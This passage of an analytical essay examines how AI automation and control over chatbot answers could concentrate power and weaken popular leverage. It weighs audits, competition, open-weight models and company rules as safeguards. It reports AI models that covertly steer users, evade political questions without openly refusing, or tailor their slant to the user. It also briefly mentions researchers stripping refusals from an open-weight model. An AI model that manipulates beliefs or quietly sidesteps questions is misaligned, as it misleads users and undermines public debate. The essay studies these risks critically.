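*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, develops this argument for economies and cultures as well as states. It holds that these systems have served human interests partly because they needed people to run. This can change without anyone planning to seize power. Each company or ministry replaces a few more people because AI does the job better or more cheaply, and people lose influence as they become less useful.

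Suppose people produce 80 of every 100 units of a country's output, and half of them go on strike. The country loses 40 units, which few governments could ignore. If AI later produces 90 of the 100 units, a strike by half the workers would reduce output by only 5.

The fourth premise is the weakest part of the argument while automation is incomplete. If the last human workers maintain the power stations that supply the AI systems, they could stop far more than a tenth of the economy. Their leverage would grow as everyone else's shrank, but a ruler can afford to pay a small group very well.

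Rulers are also limited by institutions such as courts and elections, not only by their need for labour. Norway's government collects large revenues from oil, which takes few workers to produce, but the country remains a democracy, with courts and elections that were in place before the oil. Automation therefore needn't end popular control where such institutions are strong. But it makes them harder to defend, because people whose government cancels an election have less to threaten it with if nobody needs their work.

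### Cheaper to shape, less worth shaping

AI may make beliefs cheaper to shape, but it also reduces what employers and rulers gain by motivating people. In the example based on Akerlof and Kranton's model, pride cut the expected cost of a hard-working employee from 45 to 27. If software can do the same job for 20, the firm has no reason to pay the bonus or encourage the pride. A government that taxes machines similarly gains little from citizens believing that hard work pays, as they do in Bénabou and Tirole's model.

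People's acceptance remains valuable. A company that no longer needs its warehouse workers' effort may still want them to vote against a tax on robots. In a country that counts votes honestly, automation doesn't remove the need for a majority, so the incentives in Kunievsky's model remain. A dictator with automated police needs no majority, and Weber's point that the guards must believe in their ruler no longer applies. Such a ruler might hardly bother with persuasion, leaving people free to think what they liked because their opinions would make no difference.

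The most dangerous period may therefore be before automation is complete. People still have votes and useful work then, and they may have to decide who will own the AI systems or command automated weapons. A group seeking lasting control would need to win such a decision only once. Persuasion that wears off within weeks could be enough to win a referendum, and the losers might later have no way to reverse the result.

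Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that automation could let small groups act without the cooperation of many people, and that interference with what people know could stop others from seeing this danger in time. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) argues that persuasive AI could entrench ideologies and damage a society's collective reasoning, even if no AI system seized power for itself.

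Both arguments are about systems more capable than those tested so far, and both depend on persuasion working on questions where people have strong interests and hear from the other side. Even a shift of 1 percentage point would matter in a very close vote, but someone planning to take permanent control of a country could hardly count on one.

### Audits, rivals and the right to leave

Fears of concentrated control may be exaggerated for four reasons: outsiders can audit the answers, users can switch, people can run open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), and the covert effects measured so far are small. These reasons have some force where several companies compete, but much less under a private monopoly or a state that dictates the answers.

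| Objection | Several competing companies | One private monopoly | A state mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can audit the answers | Yes, and users can act on the results | Yes, but users have nowhere to go | Mostly from abroad, and citizens may never hear the results |
| Users can switch | Yes, if they notice the tilt | No | Not legally |
| People can run open-weight models | Yes | Yes, if they have the skill and the computers | Only if they can get and use one despite the law |
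| Covert effects are small | Probably, on present evidence | Unclear, because the owner can be blunter | Unclear, for the same reason |

Audits have already worked several times. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) shows how a good audit separates political censorship from general caution. It compared how often 19 models complied with requests involving harmless political claims and with requests involving claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of the requests involving harmless claims and 18 per cent of those involving criticism of China. For ten of the models, compliance dropped by less than 10 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5 complied slightly more often when the claims were critical of China. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a method for detecting ideological shifts and tries it on Grok 4's system prompt.

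But an audit can miss a slant that depends on who is asking. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, only Grok's answers on gun control mirrored the views on abortion that users had revealed earlier in the conversation. A tester who asked about guns from a new account would have missed this. The language of the test also matters. When Liu and colleagues repeated their requests in Chinese, the Chinese models sidestepped 23 per cent of the political ones without openly refusing, compared with 2 per cent in English. An English-language audit that counted refusals would have overstated how helpful these models are to people in China.

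Auditors also lack an agreed neutral answer to compare a model's answers with. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found that the assessments differed by the model's region of origin and by the language of the question. Such a comparison can show that two models disagree, but someone still has to judge which is slanted. Changes over time are easier to interpret. If a company's chatbot suddenly starts describing the company's owner more favorably, people can reasonably ask why.

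Switching chatbots protects users only from faults that rival products don't share. Someone who left Grok would have avoided its claims about South Africa, but not the influence of state media in the web text that most developers collect. People may also switch to a slanted chatbot because they like what it tells them, in which case competition can give each group its own version of events. That is bad for public debate, but no single owner controls what everyone believes.

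Open-weight models are a stronger safeguard, because no company can change a copy that someone has already downloaded. Any bias in the weights remains in the copy, although skilled users can sometimes remove it, as *Refusal Steering* (2025) did with political refusals in a Chinese open-weight model. Most people will never do this, and a state can make it risky to try. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. DeepSeek's online service can also withhold an answer that the model might have given. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the service on 646 sensitive topics, and some produced only an error message.

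The experiment by Velez and colleagues found that covert persuasion had a small effect, which is the best evidence against the most alarming forecasts. But a monopolist has less need to be discreet, because annoyed users can't go elsewhere, and a state that controls every chatbot has even less need. Either could also answer direct questions falsely or leave a dissident's name out of history, and the experiment tested neither tactic.

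Even in a dictatorship, people can see empty shops and talk to their relatives. Control over AI answers therefore probably has the most effect on people's beliefs about events they can't observe, such as a protest in a distant city, and about what everyone else thinks.

### What the companies promise

AI companies have published rules against some of these abuses. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) includes a set of "red-line principles" based on human safety and human rights. The company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that these principles commit it never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also mentions commitments to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that its models should, by default, avoid "steering users with an agenda".

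The promise about system messages doesn't cover businesses that pay to use the model and write their own system messages. OpenAI lets these businesses customise the model's behaviour within limits, so a company chatbot that presents a pay freeze sympathetically might depart from the default without crossing the red line.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, tells its AI model Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Automation removes the limit that workers could impose by refusing to take part, and this instruction is an attempt to restore it by having the model refuse instead. Whether this works depends on training that the company controls, and later management could train a more obedient model.

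Anthropic generally prefers teaching models good judgement to giving them strict rules, and admits that this makes their behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. An inspector can easily tell whether a model broke a rule against naming a preferred candidate, but it is much harder to tell whether the model judged well what counts as an illegitimate concentration of power.

The rules also may not apply where they matter most. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, says that the constitution doesn't govern the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. When the department demanded unrestricted access for "all lawful purposes" in February 2026, Anthropic refused. The refusal is some evidence that the company will accept a conflict with a government over its limits, but its managers made that decision, and outsiders had no right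 to insist on it. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object that calling such a document a constitution risks obscuring who has the power to shape the model and who is responsible for it.

Outsiders can check compliance more easily for some routes than for others. Anyone can read a published system prompt, though they have to trust that the company is using it. Researchers can test the answers, as they did with Grok. But OpenAI's promise concerns what it does *intentionally*, and researchers can't establish intent from answers alone. They would need access to internal messages, training examples and the ratings that rewarded one answer over another. Employees have this access, and so would an auditor whom the company let in or a regulator with the power to demand records.

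A regulator with the power to audit language models protects the public only if it wants the models' answers to be honest. Pan and Xu cite a report that China's internet regulator already sends specialist teams to audit language models, focusing on whether the models respond "appropriately" to politically sensitive questions.
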